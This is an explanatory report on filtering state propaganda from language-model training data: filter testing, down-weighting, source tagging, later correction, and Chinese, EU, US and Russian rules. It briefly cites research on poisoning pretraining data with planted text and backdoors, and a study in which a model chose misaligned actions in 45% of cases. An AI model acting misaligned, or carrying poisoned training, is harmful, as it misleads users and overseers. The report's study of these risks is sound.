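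The correlation also can't predict what a filter would do. It measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together, so a model's output could express much stronger or weaker opinions than its corpus and still correlate perfectly with it. Ceron and colleagues acknowledge that their result isn't causal.

The results show that whether a filter seems balanced depends heavily on the baseline. A filter that removed 10% of each side's documents would leave the Olmo 3 ratio at 1.8 to 1. Equalizing the two sides by deletion would remove about 43% of the left-leaning documents, most of which are presumably not propaganda. Ceron and colleagues don't recommend such balancing. They argue that giving every opinion equal room could extend to defending Nazism, and ask developers to document what their corpora contain.

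The most useful baseline for testing a filter is the same corpus just before filtering, because any difference then comes from the filter. Some critics might prefer to compare the corpus with public opinion, but English-language text comes from many countries whose voters disagree. Comparing the corpus before and after filtering doesn't show whether the original was balanced, which has to be judged separately.

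### How to test a filter

Developers sometimes publish tests of a finished model's politics. Anthropic, for example, reported a score of 94% on its own evaluation of Claude's even-handedness, according to Fortune (2026). Such a test doesn't check the data filter, because later training can make a model's answers more balanced even if the filter wrongly removed far more text from one side than the other.

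A direct test of the filter could have three parts.

1. **Swap the sides in matched documents.** The developer takes real articles and exchanges the names, so that "Russian forces struck a fuel depot" becomes "Ukrainian forces struck a fuel depot". Suppose that in 60 of 500 pairs the filter removes only one version. If it treats the sides alike, about 30 of those should be the pro-Russian version. A split of 45 to 15 would be very unlikely to happen by chance. The swapped text has to remain plausible, because a filter that targets false claims should react if the swap reverses who invaded whom.

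2. **Measure errors by language and camp.** Swapped articles are artificial, so the developer also needs random samples of real documents, labelled by people from each camp. If both camps call a removed document acceptable, it is a clear false positive. The developer should count disputed documents separately.

3. **Report several cut-offs.** ProPublica's critics said it had used too low a cut-off for COMPAS, but Chouldechova found that the gap in error rates persisted at the higher one they preferred. A developer who publishes results for only one cut-off could, deliberately or not, have picked the one at which the two sides happen to look equal.

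Checking errors by political side takes the most work. To reliably distinguish a false positive rate of 1% from one of 2%, the developer needs about 2,300 acceptable documents from each camp, in each language. Missed propaganda is even harder to measure. In the CulturaX example at the lowest cut-off, only about one in 570 of the remaining documents is state-coordinated, so people who read 1,000 of them would find about two. To find more, the developer can sample more heavily from documents that scored just below the cut-off, as long as the final calculation corrects for this.

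If the test finds a gap between languages, the developer can set a separate cut-off for each, since the filter already identifies the language. Separate cut-offs for political camps are harder to defend. The developer would first need a classifier to assign every document to a camp, and that classifier would make its own errors. The developer would then have to explain why a text from one camp needs a higher score before the filter removes it.

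## Choosing between removal, down-weighting and tagging

After a filter flags a document, developers have to decide what to do with it. They usually delete it, but they can also show it to the model less often, mark it with its source, add other text to balance it, or leave the corpus unchanged and correct the finished model.

An invented case helps to compare these options. An exiled Belarusian news site publishes an article in Belarusian about a crackdown on a protest. The article quotes a state television report, then uses hospital records and witnesses to show that the report was false. A propaganda filter flags the article because half of its words came from state television.

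*SWARM* (2026) is a set of 2,183 search results in nine languages. Trained coders labelled each page by whether it supported a Russian propaganda narrative. Smaller language models tested on it flagged too many pages because they confused writing about a narrative with endorsing it. The best model had an F1 of only 0.73.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that compares removal, down-weighting and tagging on propaganda. In the closest study, Waight and colleagues trained Llama further on scripted news but didn't test ways of handling it. The other experiments used toxic posts, dangerous biology, ordinary news or text about AI, so their results may not apply to propaganda.

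### Removing the article, or only its copies

O'Brien and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that removal can work. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and their strictest filter removed about 8% of the pretraining documents. On one of two tests of dangerous biology, the filtered models did no better than guessing. They also relearned the subject slowly when the researchers trained them further on about 300 million tokens of it.

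O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works well for precise knowledge, which comes from a few documents, but less well for tendencies such as toxicity, which don't depend on any particular fact. Propaganda can involve both precise claims and tendencies. A false story about how one protester died is precise, so removal might keep it out of the model. A habit of describing the government favourably is closer to a tendency, and may persist even if every flagged article is removed.

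Removal is the harshest option for the Belarusian article because the model then learns nothing from the hospital records. Errors like this also accumulate, and Bergmanis and colleagues acknowledge that TildeOpen may have lost some cultural nuance through strict filtering.

A developer could instead remove only duplicates, which takes no political judgement. If 300 sites reprint a ministry statement, the model trains on it once, and the Belarusian article stays. Widely reprinted independent reporting is also cut to one copy. But the software only detects documents that are almost entirely the same, so it misses pages that copy a few paragraphs of a script. Removing duplicates may also do little against planted text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that it didn't affect how much injected text survived filtering.

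### Showing the text less often

Down-weighting means that the program that assembles the training data picks flagged documents less often than others. If they make up a share s of the corpus and the developer gives them a weight w, their new share is:

new share = w × s ÷ (1 − s + w × s)

Giving state-coordinated text a weight of 0.25 would reduce its share of the Chinese documents in CulturaX from 1.64% to about 0.4%, and its share of the Chinese documents about Central Committee plenums from 24% to about 7%. The model would still train on some of the official account.

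The Belarusian article would have a one in four chance of reaching the model. A developer can also tie the weight to the classifier's score, so that documents scoring 0.79 and 0.81 get almost the same weight and the cut-off matters less.

Down-weighting has two drawbacks. A quarter of the Chinese text is still about 780,000 documents, and the earlier research on planted backdoors suggests that the number of documents can matter more than their share. It is also hard to check from outside, because someone who finds the article missing from a published corpus can't tell whether the classifier or chance kept it out.

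### Tagging the text with its source

A tag keeps the document and tells the model where it came from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested a simple version:

1. For the first 90% of training, they put each page's domain in front of its text, as in "URL: en.wikipedia.org".
2. The model had to predict the words of the page but not the address.
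3. For the last 10%, they left the addresses out, because a model that has always had an address does worse without one.

A model with 1.6 billion parameters, trained this way on 160 billion tokens, averaged 56.7% across ten tests. An ordinary model needed 240 billion tokens to match it. Adding a web address to the prompt also changed the tagged model's answers. It scored 7.3 points higher on common-sense questions with a trivia site's address than with that of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for offensive posts.

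Scrambled addresses also helped, so the tags seem to work mainly by grouping documents from the same source. A developer could therefore tag every page with its domain without having to call anything propaganda.

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, tagged English-language news with its web address, country and continent. They asked questions whose answers depend on the country, such as which agency publishes the census, and checked whether the model's preferred answer changed correctly when the prompt named another country. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on tagged text switched correctly in 24.1% of pairs, compared with 21.4% for one trained without tags. In a related test, the web address alone provided most of the benefit. Tags couldn't make up for missing text, since models that had seen no news from a continent were worse at predicting news from there, with or without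 tags.

In those questions, each answer is right somewhere. A propaganda claim may be false everywhere, and the developer wants the model to treat it as one source's claim. The evidence that tags can do this is mixed:

- *Taken out of context* (2023) trained models on conflicting descriptions of invented chatbots from two named news sources. When other training examples agreed with one source, the models also followed that source on chatbots the examples didn't cover.
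- Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, trained a Llama model on 40,000 invented documents supporting a false claim, mixed with as many ordinary web pages. Disclaimers at the top of the false documents barely reduced the model's acceptance of plausible claims.
- *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) had more success with behaviour. When bad training examples came with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", the model learned the narrow task but showed far less bad behaviour elsewhere.

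Labels may therefore limit the influence of a tone or habit better than that of a plausible falsehood. O'Brien and colleagues suspect roughly the reverse about removal. If that holds for propaganda, a developer should remove a few specific fabrications and tag the much larger amount of one-sided text. This is only a hypothesis, because the experiments used different models and kinds of text.

The Belarusian article could be accurately tagged with its domain, but a "propaganda" tag would be false. The model might then associate the exiled site's name and arguments with propaganda, which could be worse than deleting the article. Some safety research does use tags that mark text as unsafe. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) scatters a warning marker through unsafe passages so that the developer can later steer the model away from text likely to contain the marker. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions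 During Pretraining?* (2026) also describes rewriting harmful text with added context, but a rewritten news article would no longer be the reporter's account.

State-coordinated text often appears on sites other than the state's own, so a domain tag would often identify the site that reprinted a script rather than the ministry that wrote it.

Tags that describe who controls an outlet can also go out of date. In 2025 State Media Monitor, the database that Li and colleagues used to find state media, changed its label for the parent agency of Voice of America and Radio Free Europe from independent to controlled. A developer who had tagged the two outlets' pages, rather than deleted them, could update the label and keep the old one for articles from 2015 without having to find the pages again.

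### Adding independent text

A developer can also keep the flagged text and add more text by other people in the same language. Going by Li and colleagues' figures, this would matter most for Uyghur and Belarusian, where state media make up 17.8% and 7.8% of the pages in FineWeb. About 60% of the Belarusian state media pages come from outlets labelled as controlled, though that share may include Radio Free Europe's Belarusian service, because the researchers applied the 2025 labels to every year.

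To halve propaganda's share of a language's corpus by adding other text, a developer would have to double the size of that corpus. New crawls may not supply the text needed. In English crawls, controlled outlets' share of state-media pages rose from 39% in 2013 to 93% in 2025, probably in part because independent broadcasters opted out.

One experiment suggests the effort could be worthwhile. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) studied how text about AI affects a model's behaviour. The model trained on unfiltered text chose misaligned actions in 45% of cases on one set of questions. Adding artificial documents about well-behaved AI systems, at about 1% of the training tokens, reduced this to 9%. Filtering out text about AI also helped, but much less. However, the added documents described the behaviour the researchers wanted, and people dealing with propaganda in training data would have to agree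 on what behaviour they want.

Adding text can also have unintended effects. O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology text to the training data to crowd out dangerous knowledge, but this often raised their filtered models' scores on tests of dangerous biology.

Adding training data is as political a choice as removing it. *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026) further trained copies of one model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. In simulated debates, the Wikipedia version adopted left-wing users' positions 13.1 percentage points more often than right-wing users' positions, while the Grokipedia version adopted them 1.2 points less often.

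### Correcting the finished model

Bad text can perhaps stay in the corpus if later training counteracts it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained small Olmo models on a fixed amount of clean web text plus posts from 4chan, which made up between 0% and 25% of the total. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic, including steering, which finds the pattern in a model's internal numbers that accompanies toxicity and shifts the numbers away from it while the model writes. The table gives toxicity scores on one test, on a scale of 0 to 100.

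| Correction | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |
| Training on preferred answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |

Before correction, the model trained with toxic text produced more toxic output than the model trained without it, but after correction it produced less. Li, Chen and colleagues think it had formed a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which made toxicity easier to suppress. Steering worked less well when toxic text made up more than 10% of the training data. Strong steering reduced toxicity further but made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text.

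They also gave a model trained on clean data tags showing how toxic each passage was. A yes-or-no tag cut the score in the table from 41.4 to 19.0, but toxicity on a second test fell only from 31.2 to 30.1.

Toxic posts are easier to recognize than calm, one-sided reports. Steering a model away from propaganda would also require a set of labelled examples, and mislabelled articles could distort the set just as they distort a filter.

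Other methods avoid labelling text as propaganda. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) used about 1,000 prompts to train a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model to be consistent, which substantially reduced its political bias without people labelling anything as left or right. But balanced answers don't prove that the slant is gone. *The Neutral Mask* (2026) pushed a model's internal numbers in partisan directions before and after its later training. The numbers moved equally far both times, but only the version before that training wrote partisan text.

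Later training can also add a slant. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven open models before and after this training. They gave the models incidents, such as one country shooting down another's military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 was close to neutral about China after pretraining, but later training made it favour China by odds of about 18 to 1. Six of the seven models moved in the direction associated with their developer's country or region, though with so few models that could be chance. The models may also have had earlier leanings that the test didn't bring out. Still, a developer that filtered only the corpus could miss a slant from its own later training.

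Retrieval is the easiest stage to change, because a company can edit a list of blocked sites, such as the one GDI tried, in minutes. Warning labels on search results look gentler than blocking but may not work. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) gave two models multiple-choice questions with a suggested answer and told them the source of the suggestion was right 0% of the time. Both models still shifted towards the suggested answer.

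### Recognizing propaganda

Some critics of removal argue that a model that has never seen propaganda can't recognize or explain it, for example when a user pastes in a state television report and asks what is misleading about it. The results of Li, Chen and colleagues give this argument some support, since their models got steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan posts in the training data rose.

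People who favor removal usually reply that analysis and quotation of propaganda stay in the corpus. Histories, fact-checks and court judgments describe propaganda in detail, and people learn about wartime posters from books that reproduce only a few of them.

That reply depends on the filter being able to tell analysis of propaganda from propaganda itself. The filter flagged the Belarusian article, which is exactly the kind of text the reply relies on. The errors in *SWARM* suggest that such articles are especially at risk of being flagged. Before using this reply, a developer should read a random sample of the removed documents and count how many criticize the propaganda they quote.

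Even a perfect filter would leave mostly short extracts, which may not show a model how propagandists build an argument over a whole broadcast. A developer could keep a modest sample of original propaganda with source tags, and anyone who has trained a propaganda classifier already has such a sample.

### What a wrong label costs

| Option | What happens to the Belarusian article | How the developer can fix the mistake |
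|---|---|---|
| Removal | The model never sees it | Restore it for the next model, if a copy exists |
| Removing duplicates | One copy stays | Usually no mistake to fix |
| Down-weighting to 0.25 | It has a one in four chance of inclusion | Change the weight for the next model |
| Domain tag | It stays, with an accurate tag | No mistake to fix |
| "Propaganda" tag | It stays, but may discredit its publisher | Change the tag for the next model |
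| Adding independent text | It stays, alongside more independent articles | No mistake to fix |
| Correction in later training | It stays, but may serve as an example of what to avoid | Repeat the later training |
| Blocking at retrieval | It stays in the corpus, but the chatbot can't find it | Edit the list |

The options also differ in who can find the mistake. The exiled site's editors can search a published corpus for their domain, see the wrong tag and object. If the developer had deleted the article, the editors would find nothing and couldn't tell whether it was missing because of a political judgement or a failed download.

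Developers should use milder treatments when the propaganda label is more doubtful. Adding domain tags and removing duplicates don't depend on that label, so a developer can do both across the whole corpus. Down-weighting suits documents that a classifier flags but nobody has read. Deletion is easiest to defend for specific fabrications that a person has checked, and the developer should keep a copy of anything deleted.

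## Government rules on what a corpus may contain

Governments sometimes influence these choices. China has a national standard for the content of training data, the European Union bans the distribution of certain Russian outlets, and the US government sets political conditions for the models it buys. Only the Chinese standard clearly applies to the corpus. The EU ban mainly concerns what people publish, and the US conditions mainly concern what a finished model writes.

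### China's training data standard

China's rules are in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a standard issued by the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China. It took effect on 1 November 2025. The drafters came from government bodies, universities and companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek. Its number, GB/T 45654, marks it as recommended rather than compulsory. But companies must register chatbots that could influence public opinion before launching them, and the standard is meant to support that registration.

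It lists 31 kinds of risk, and 29 of them define the "illegal and unhealthy" information that developers must keep out of training data. Eight of the 29 are violations of "socialist core values":

- inciting people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system
- endangering national security and interests, or harming the national image
- inciting separatism, or undermining national unity and social stability
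- promoting terrorism or extremism
- promoting ethnic hatred
- promoting violence, obscenity or pornography
- spreading false and harmful information
- anything else that laws and regulations prohibit

The other 21 cover discrimination, commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and harm to other people's rights, such as defamation.

China's list of content to filter out of training data doesn't include propaganda. A scripted article from a Party newspaper would normally pass, while an exiled journalist's report on a crackdown could count as harming the national image. A filter that follows the list could therefore increase the share of state-coordinated text in a Chinese corpus.

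A developer who follows the standard works through these steps:

1. Before collecting data from a source, the developer checks a random sample. If more than 5% of it is illegal or unhealthy, the developer may not collect from that source.
2. After collecting the data, the developer samples each source again and discards any that exceeds 5%.
3. The developer uses several sources for each language and combines foreign and domestic ones "reasonably". "Foreign" includes Hong Kong, Macao and Taiwan.
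4. The developer filters all the remaining data with keywords, classifiers, manual checks or other methods. The keyword list should have at least 10,000 entries and get an update at least once a week.
5. People check at least 4,000 random items of each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% must be acceptable.
6. Software checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% must be acceptable.

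The 5% limit is in the main text of the standard, while the details of the keyword list and the two final checks come from an appendix of reference methods.

The 5% limit can remove a lot of acceptable text. If 600 of a news site's 10,000 articles break the rules, the developer loses the other 9,400 too. But a "source" can be a single domain or an entire public dataset, so the same site might be accepted as a small part of a large dataset. The developer would then have to filter out only the 600 articles.

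The manual check is statistically sound for its purpose. It covers 4,000 items and requires 96% of them to comply, so a corpus in which 5% of items break the rules would almost always fail. One in which 3% break them would almost always pass, and in a corpus of a billion documents that would be 30 million forbidden ones.

A forbidden article left in the corpus lowers the score, but neither check counts acceptable text that the filter deleted. A developer who is unsure about an article therefore has a reason to remove it.

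The standard also regulates outputs. At least 90% of a model's sampled answers must avoid all 31 risks. The developer needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs". A chatbot can't comply by declining to discuss politics, so it has to answer from whatever political text remains after filtering.

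It isn't clear how strictly the authorities enforce these rules. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, which translated the standard, doubts that the more demanding measures can be enforced while Chinese companies are competing so intensely.

### The EU's ban on Russian state media

On 1 March 2022, days after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the Council of the EU, which represents the member governments, banned the broadcasting of several RT channels and Sputnik. Under the ban, "operators" may not broadcast a listed outlet's content, or "enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to" broadcasting it, including over the internet.

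The list later grew to 32 outlets, according to *Defending Democracy*, an article from the British defence think tank RUSI. The article also reports that some Russian outlets, including the state news agency TASS, remained legal in the EU. In 2026 the Council extended the ban to websites that mirror the banned outlets, according to *Russia's war of aggression against Ukraine*, a statement from the EEAS, the EU's diplomatic service. The Council has since renewed the ban until 31 July 2027, according to the EEAS.

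RT France challenged the ban in court and lost. In *RT France v Council* (Case T-125/22, 2022), the General Court of the European Union accepted that the ban restricted freedom of expression. Such a restriction is lawful only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the freedom intact, serves a recognized public interest and is proportionate.

The judges first examined whether the Russian state controlled RT France. The channel's owner received almost all its money from the Russian state budget, and the RT group's editor-in-chief had described the group as an "information arm" for use against the West in wartime. RT France replied that the French state also funds a news channel, France 24. But when the judges asked RT France for legislation or public documents that guaranteed its editorial independence, it couldn't point to any.

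The judges then examined what RT France had broadcast, mainly between 24 and 27 February 2022. Guests repeatedly called the invasion defensive, and presenters rarely challenged them. On-screen captions referred to Donetsk and Luhansk as republics, as the Russian government did. RT France submitted clips with other opinions, but the judges found that these didn't make its coverage balanced.

Finally, the court considered milder measures, but thought that banning only certain content would be practically impossible on a rolling news channel and that a warning banner would have little effect. It also gave weight to the ban being temporary, and to RT France still being able to do research and interviews in the EU and broadcast elsewhere.

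The ruling therefore doesn't treat state ownership alone as proof of propaganda. Parts of its reasoning apply poorly to a corpus. The judges stressed the immediate power of television and the urgency of the war's first days, but a corpus consists of text, much of it written years earlier. A developer can sort articles one at a time, which the court thought impractical for live television. A model trained without the banned text also stays the same if the ban expires.

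Some legal scholars reject the reasoning even for television. Ó Fathaigh and Voorhoof (2022), in *Case Law, EU*, call the judgment "arguably" a deeply problematic application of European and international law. Baade, in *EU Sanctions Against Propaganda for War*, argues that the only viable justification for the ban on RT is the prohibition of propaganda for war in international human rights law. That justification would give a developer little reason to delete RT articles that don't promote war, such as football reports.

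### Does the EU ban apply to training?

Bergmanis and colleagues note that many websites linked to propaganda are banned in the EU, and that they used blocklists of such sites for TildeOpen. The ban's wording doesn't clearly require developers to block these sites, because it restricts broadcasting, and training a model on an RT article doesn't by itself show the article to anyone.

Three people in Germany face criminal charges over RT videos that appeared on a blog four times in 2023. Readers had donated about €60,000 to the site. The Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) ruled in their case, *Case C-67/25*, on 2 July that an "operator" is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available or transmitting it to the public. An operator doesn't need to make a profit or publish on any particular scale.

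This is a broad definition, but it still depends on the public receiving the content. No EU court appears to have decided whether it covers AI training. The most plausible reading separates three situations:

- **Training in private.** The developer copies RT articles to its own servers and trains a model on them. The public receives a model, not the articles, so the ban probably doesn't apply.
- **Publishing the corpus.** Anyone can download the articles, so the developer may be making banned content available.
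- **Reproducing articles in answers.** If a chatbot recites or closely summarizes RT's reporting for users in the EU, the company that runs it may be doing the same.

A prosecutor could argue that training "contributes" to broadcasting if the model later repeats the text. DFRLab showed that this can happen by getting a Llama model to continue an RT article almost word for word. Dropping the banned domains is therefore a sensible precaution for a developer in the EU, but that doesn't make it a legal duty.

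Retrieval is the more immediate problem. The Insider reports that Reporters Without Borders tested chatbots in June and August and found that ChatGPT, Claude and Grok would reproduce material from sanctioned outlets on request. Removing RT from the corpus wouldn't prevent this if the chatbot could still open RT's website. The European Commission (2026) advises that media may use extracts from the banned outlets to inform people objectively. But the Court of Justice held in the July ruling that the Commission's published advice on the sanctions isn't legally binding, so a chatbot company can't safely rely on it.

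In August 2026 the European Commission classified ChatGPT as a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. OpenAI must therefore follow tougher rules on issues such as illegal content or risk fines, according to The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026). These rules apply to the service, not to the model's training data.

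The EU ban names outlets rather than domains, so a developer can't copy a list of websites from the law to apply it to a corpus. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a think tank, tested whether internet providers in six EU countries were blocking 58 domains linked to 26 banned outlets. The providers failed to block them in 76% of tests, Chicago Star Media reported. ISD blamed this partly on the Commission's failure to maintain a definitive list of domains. Two developers following the ban could therefore remove different pages.

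### Latvia and Estonia

Some EU countries block more sites than the EU requires. Bergmanis and colleagues cite the websites restricted by Latvia's National Electronic Mass Media Council, which licenses broadcasters and can have websites blocked. The council's decisions apply to people in Latvia, but when Tilde copies them into a filter, they affect a 34-language model that anyone in the world can download.

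The council's decisions can also affect opponents of the Russian government. In December 2022 it revoked the licence of TV Rain, an independent Russian channel that had moved to Latvia after the invasion. A presenter had suggested on air that the channel had helped get equipment to Russian soldiers, and the council considered the channel a threat to national security. TV Rain dismissed the presenter and denied helping the army. A few weeks later the Dutch media regulator gave the channel a licence. A filter that followed the Latvian decision would have excluded a channel licensed in another EU country.

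Estonia has also banned Russian outlets that aren't on the EU list, according to RUSI. By contrast, developers don't have to act on the results of the 2026 propaganda benchmark from the Institute of the Estonian Language, a state research body. The benchmark may still influence what Estonian agencies and companies buy.

The benchmark measures agreement with the institute's judgement of 14 narratives. A Russian state institute could use the same design to rank models on resistance to "Western propaganda", and might get nearly the opposite order. To judge either benchmark, an outsider would need to see the questions, the approved answers and the evidence for those answers.

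### American rules on political neutrality

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025). It doesn't regulate AI companies in general. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles:

- **Truth-seeking.** Models must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty.
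- **Ideological neutrality.** Models must not manipulate answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally encode partisan judgements in a model's outputs, unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

The order requires the models that agencies buy to be "developed in accordance with" these principles, and that wording could cover the choice of training data. But both principles describe outputs, and neither requires or forbids any particular document in a corpus.

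The White House budget office issued the detailed guidance, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), in December 2025. It gave agencies until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Agencies must ask every seller for a usage policy, documents describing the model, guidance for users and a way to report biased answers. The guidance's version of the neutrality principle no longer mentions DEI. The guidance expires after two years unless the budget office extends it.

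The guidance comes closest to addressing the corpus in its optional questions. An agency may ask about pretraining steps that affect factual accuracy, about training done abroad, and about changes made to comply with a foreign government's regulation. A company might therefore have to disclose that it had filtered its data to meet the Chinese standard or dropped RT because of the EU ban.

Neither the order nor the guidance settles whether a propaganda filter would violate the neutrality principle. An official could argue that a filter that removes one country's media encodes a political judgement. The developer could reply that the filter improves accuracy. It could also publish the filter's criteria, since the order lets sellers meet the neutrality requirement partly by disclosing documents about the model.

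Agencies are now writing the principles into contracts. The Department of Energy (2026) described the principles in a May 2026 letter on purchasing. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, proposed a standard contract clause in March 2026. By June it was seeking comments on a heavily revised version, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026).

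In March 2025 Jim Jordan, the Republican chairman of the House Judiciary Committee, asked 16 technology companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, for their past communications with the Biden administration. He wanted to find out whether officials had pressed the companies to censor lawful speech in AI products. His letters didn't set rules for a corpus, but they could make a company more cautious about discussing a propaganda filter with officials.

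### What the Supreme Court has decided

Two Supreme Court rulings from 2024 concern social media, but they affect how far American officials can go with AI.

*Moody v. NetChoice* dealt with laws in Florida and Texas that limited how platforms moderate posts. The Texas law stopped large platforms from removing posts because of their viewpoint. The Supreme Court sent both cases back to lower courts, but the majority said that a platform expresses itself when it chooses what to include in a feed, and that a state can't interfere with that choice to impose its own idea of ideological balance. NewsGuard relied on this ruling in its lawsuit against the FTC.

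A developer could argue that choosing a corpus is like editing an anthology, so a law requiring equal amounts of left-wing and right-wing text would be unconstitutional. A state could answer that nobody reads a corpus, and that a developer who selects text by an automated score isn't expressing anything. Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised a related doubt in *Moody*, asking whether a platform is still expressing its own views if it lets an AI tool decide which posts are hateful. The Supreme Court has not applied *Moody* to a training corpus.

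*Moody* limits what the government can require of private companies, but the government has more freedom when it is the customer. It can specify the product it wants, though it can't always use a contract or grant to control what the other party says elsewhere. This distinction is hard to apply to pretraining. A company can give the government's chatbot separate instructions, but it would rarely train a separate base model for one customer. A contract that controlled the corpus could therefore change the answers everyone else gets.

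In *Murthy v. Missouri*, two states and five social media users accused the Biden administration of pressing platforms to remove posts, many of them about COVID-19. The Supreme Court ruled against them by six votes to three without deciding whether the pressure was legal. It held that they lacked standing because they hadn't adequately linked the platforms' decisions about their posts to particular officials or shown that the same thing was likely to happen again.

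A publisher whose articles were filtered out of a corpus would find this even harder. The social media users knew which of their posts the platforms had restricted, but a publisher may not know that a filter removed anything, let alone that an official had asked for it. Unlawful government pressure on a training filter could therefore go unchallenged.

### Russia

Russia doesn't appear to have a rule in force that, like the Chinese standard, sets content requirements for training data. The official who called for state ideology in Russian AI was describing a goal, not an existing legal requirement.

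Russian law instead controls what people can publish, by banning "discrediting" the army, "LGBT propaganda" and extremist material. The Justice Ministry keeps a public list of extremist material, and courts decide what to add to it. It is illegal to distribute listed works to the public, or to store them for that purpose. As with the EU ban, this wording doesn't clearly cover a developer who only trains a model on the text. A developer whose chatbot repeated the text to Russian users would be at much greater risk.

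Laws that restrict online publishing also shape the corpus, because they limit what crawlers can collect. A government that controls publishing may have little need for a separate rule on training data.

### How the rules compare

| | China's standard | EU ban | US order | Russian publishing laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Training data and outputs | Distribution to the public | Mainly outputs of models the government buys | Publication and distribution |
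| Who writes the criteria | State agencies, with companies and universities | Member governments | The president and the budget office | Parliament, with courts adding to the extremism list |
| Are they public? | Yes, but developers can keep their keyword lists secret | Yes, but without a definitive list of domains | Yes, but with key terms undefined | Yes, but with very broad terms |
| Can a court review them? | Little prospect of independent review | Yes, and the General Court upheld the ban | Partly: the order creates no enforceable rights, but companies can bring constitutional claims | Formally yes, but courts rarely oppose the government in political cases |
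| Does it forbid content, or forbid excluding it? | Forbids content, and forbids refusing some questions | Forbids content | Forbids slanted outputs, and could discourage some filters | Forbids content |

A developer who sells worldwide may be unable to satisfy all of these governments with one corpus. The Chinese standard bars text that undermines "national unity", which could include a Taiwanese newspaper's case for independence. If the developer removes such text for every customer, Chinese rules affect answers in Europe and America. The developer could instead train separate models, but that costs far more.

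### Should governments define propaganda?

The best argument for government rules is that developers otherwise make the decision privately, and voters can't replace a company's data team the way they can replace a government. A law is public, and in a country with independent courts its targets can challenge it. RT France had a hearing before 15 judges, who examined its broadcasts and gave written reasons. A newspaper on a developer's blocklist gets no hearing or written reasons. A law also applies to every company, so a careful developer doesn't lose business to a careless one.

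This argument is weaker for some democratic rules than for others. Member governments adopted the EU ban as a sanction, and the European Parliament didn't vote on the regulation, although it called for similar measures the same day. Trump's order came from an elected president, but Congress didn't pass it.

The main argument against state definitions is that governments produce propaganda themselves and are unlikely to define the word to cover their own. The EU list contains Russian outlets, the American order singles out ideas that the president's party opposes, and China's list protects the state's image. Each government can give reasons for its choice, but none of these rules applies the same standard to the government's own publicity.

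A coalition led by the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) objects that the proposed American contract clause uses terms such as "objectivity" without explaining how developers should measure them. The coalition warns that officials could misuse such vague terms for political purposes. A later president could keep the words "ideological dogmas" and apply them to the opposite side.

The case for government authority is strongest when a rule names particular outlets, is based on published evidence, expires unless the government renews it, and a court can overturn it. The EU ban comes close to this for broadcasting. The case is much weaker when officials write a general definition and leave developers to apply it to billions of pages, because the developer's classifier then makes most of the decisions and a court has no individual decision to review.

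## Giving reasons, hearing appeals and allowing outside checks

Social media companies have had to defend removing political posts for much longer than AI developers have had to defend their filters. The companies have reversed some removals, usually after someone outside the company noticed a mistake.

### Four moderation decisions that companies reversed

On 8 February 2021 Facebook began removing posts that called COVID-19 man-made. It was expanding its list of debunked claims after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, according to *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (Rosen, 2020), a page the company kept updating. On 26 May Facebook lifted the ban, citing "ongoing investigations into the origin of COVID-19". President Biden had just ordered his aides to look into the question, according to *Facebook no longer banning posts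 calling coronavirus 'man-made'* (Reuters, 2021).

The reversal showed only that Facebook had treated an open question as settled for 107 days, not that the claim was true. Facebook published its list of banned claims, so anyone who followed the scientific debate could see that one of them was still in dispute. After May, a training-data filter that had learned from that list would have kept removing articles that made the claim unless the developer changed the labels and retrained it.

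The second case took two days. On 14 October 2020, three weeks before the US presidential election, the *New York Post* published a story about Joe Biden's son Hunter, using unverified emails reportedly from a laptop. Twitter stopped users from sharing the link, even in private messages. It applied a rule against distributing "content obtained without authorization", according to The Week's *Twitter announces 'stunning policy reversal' after New York Post article block*. The Washington Times (2020) reported that people who followed an existing link saw a warning that it was "unsafe".

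Twitter took hours to tell users why they couldn't share the New York Post's Hunter Biden story, according to MPR News' *Twitter changes hacked content rules after Biden story furor* (2020). Late on 15 October, Vijaya Gadde, its head of legal and policy, narrowed the rule so that Twitter would remove hacked material only if the hackers or people working with them shared it directly. The newspaper's account stayed locked until 30 October, after senators had accused Twitter of censorship at a hearing (DW's *Twitter backs down in NY Post Hunter Biden row* (2020)).

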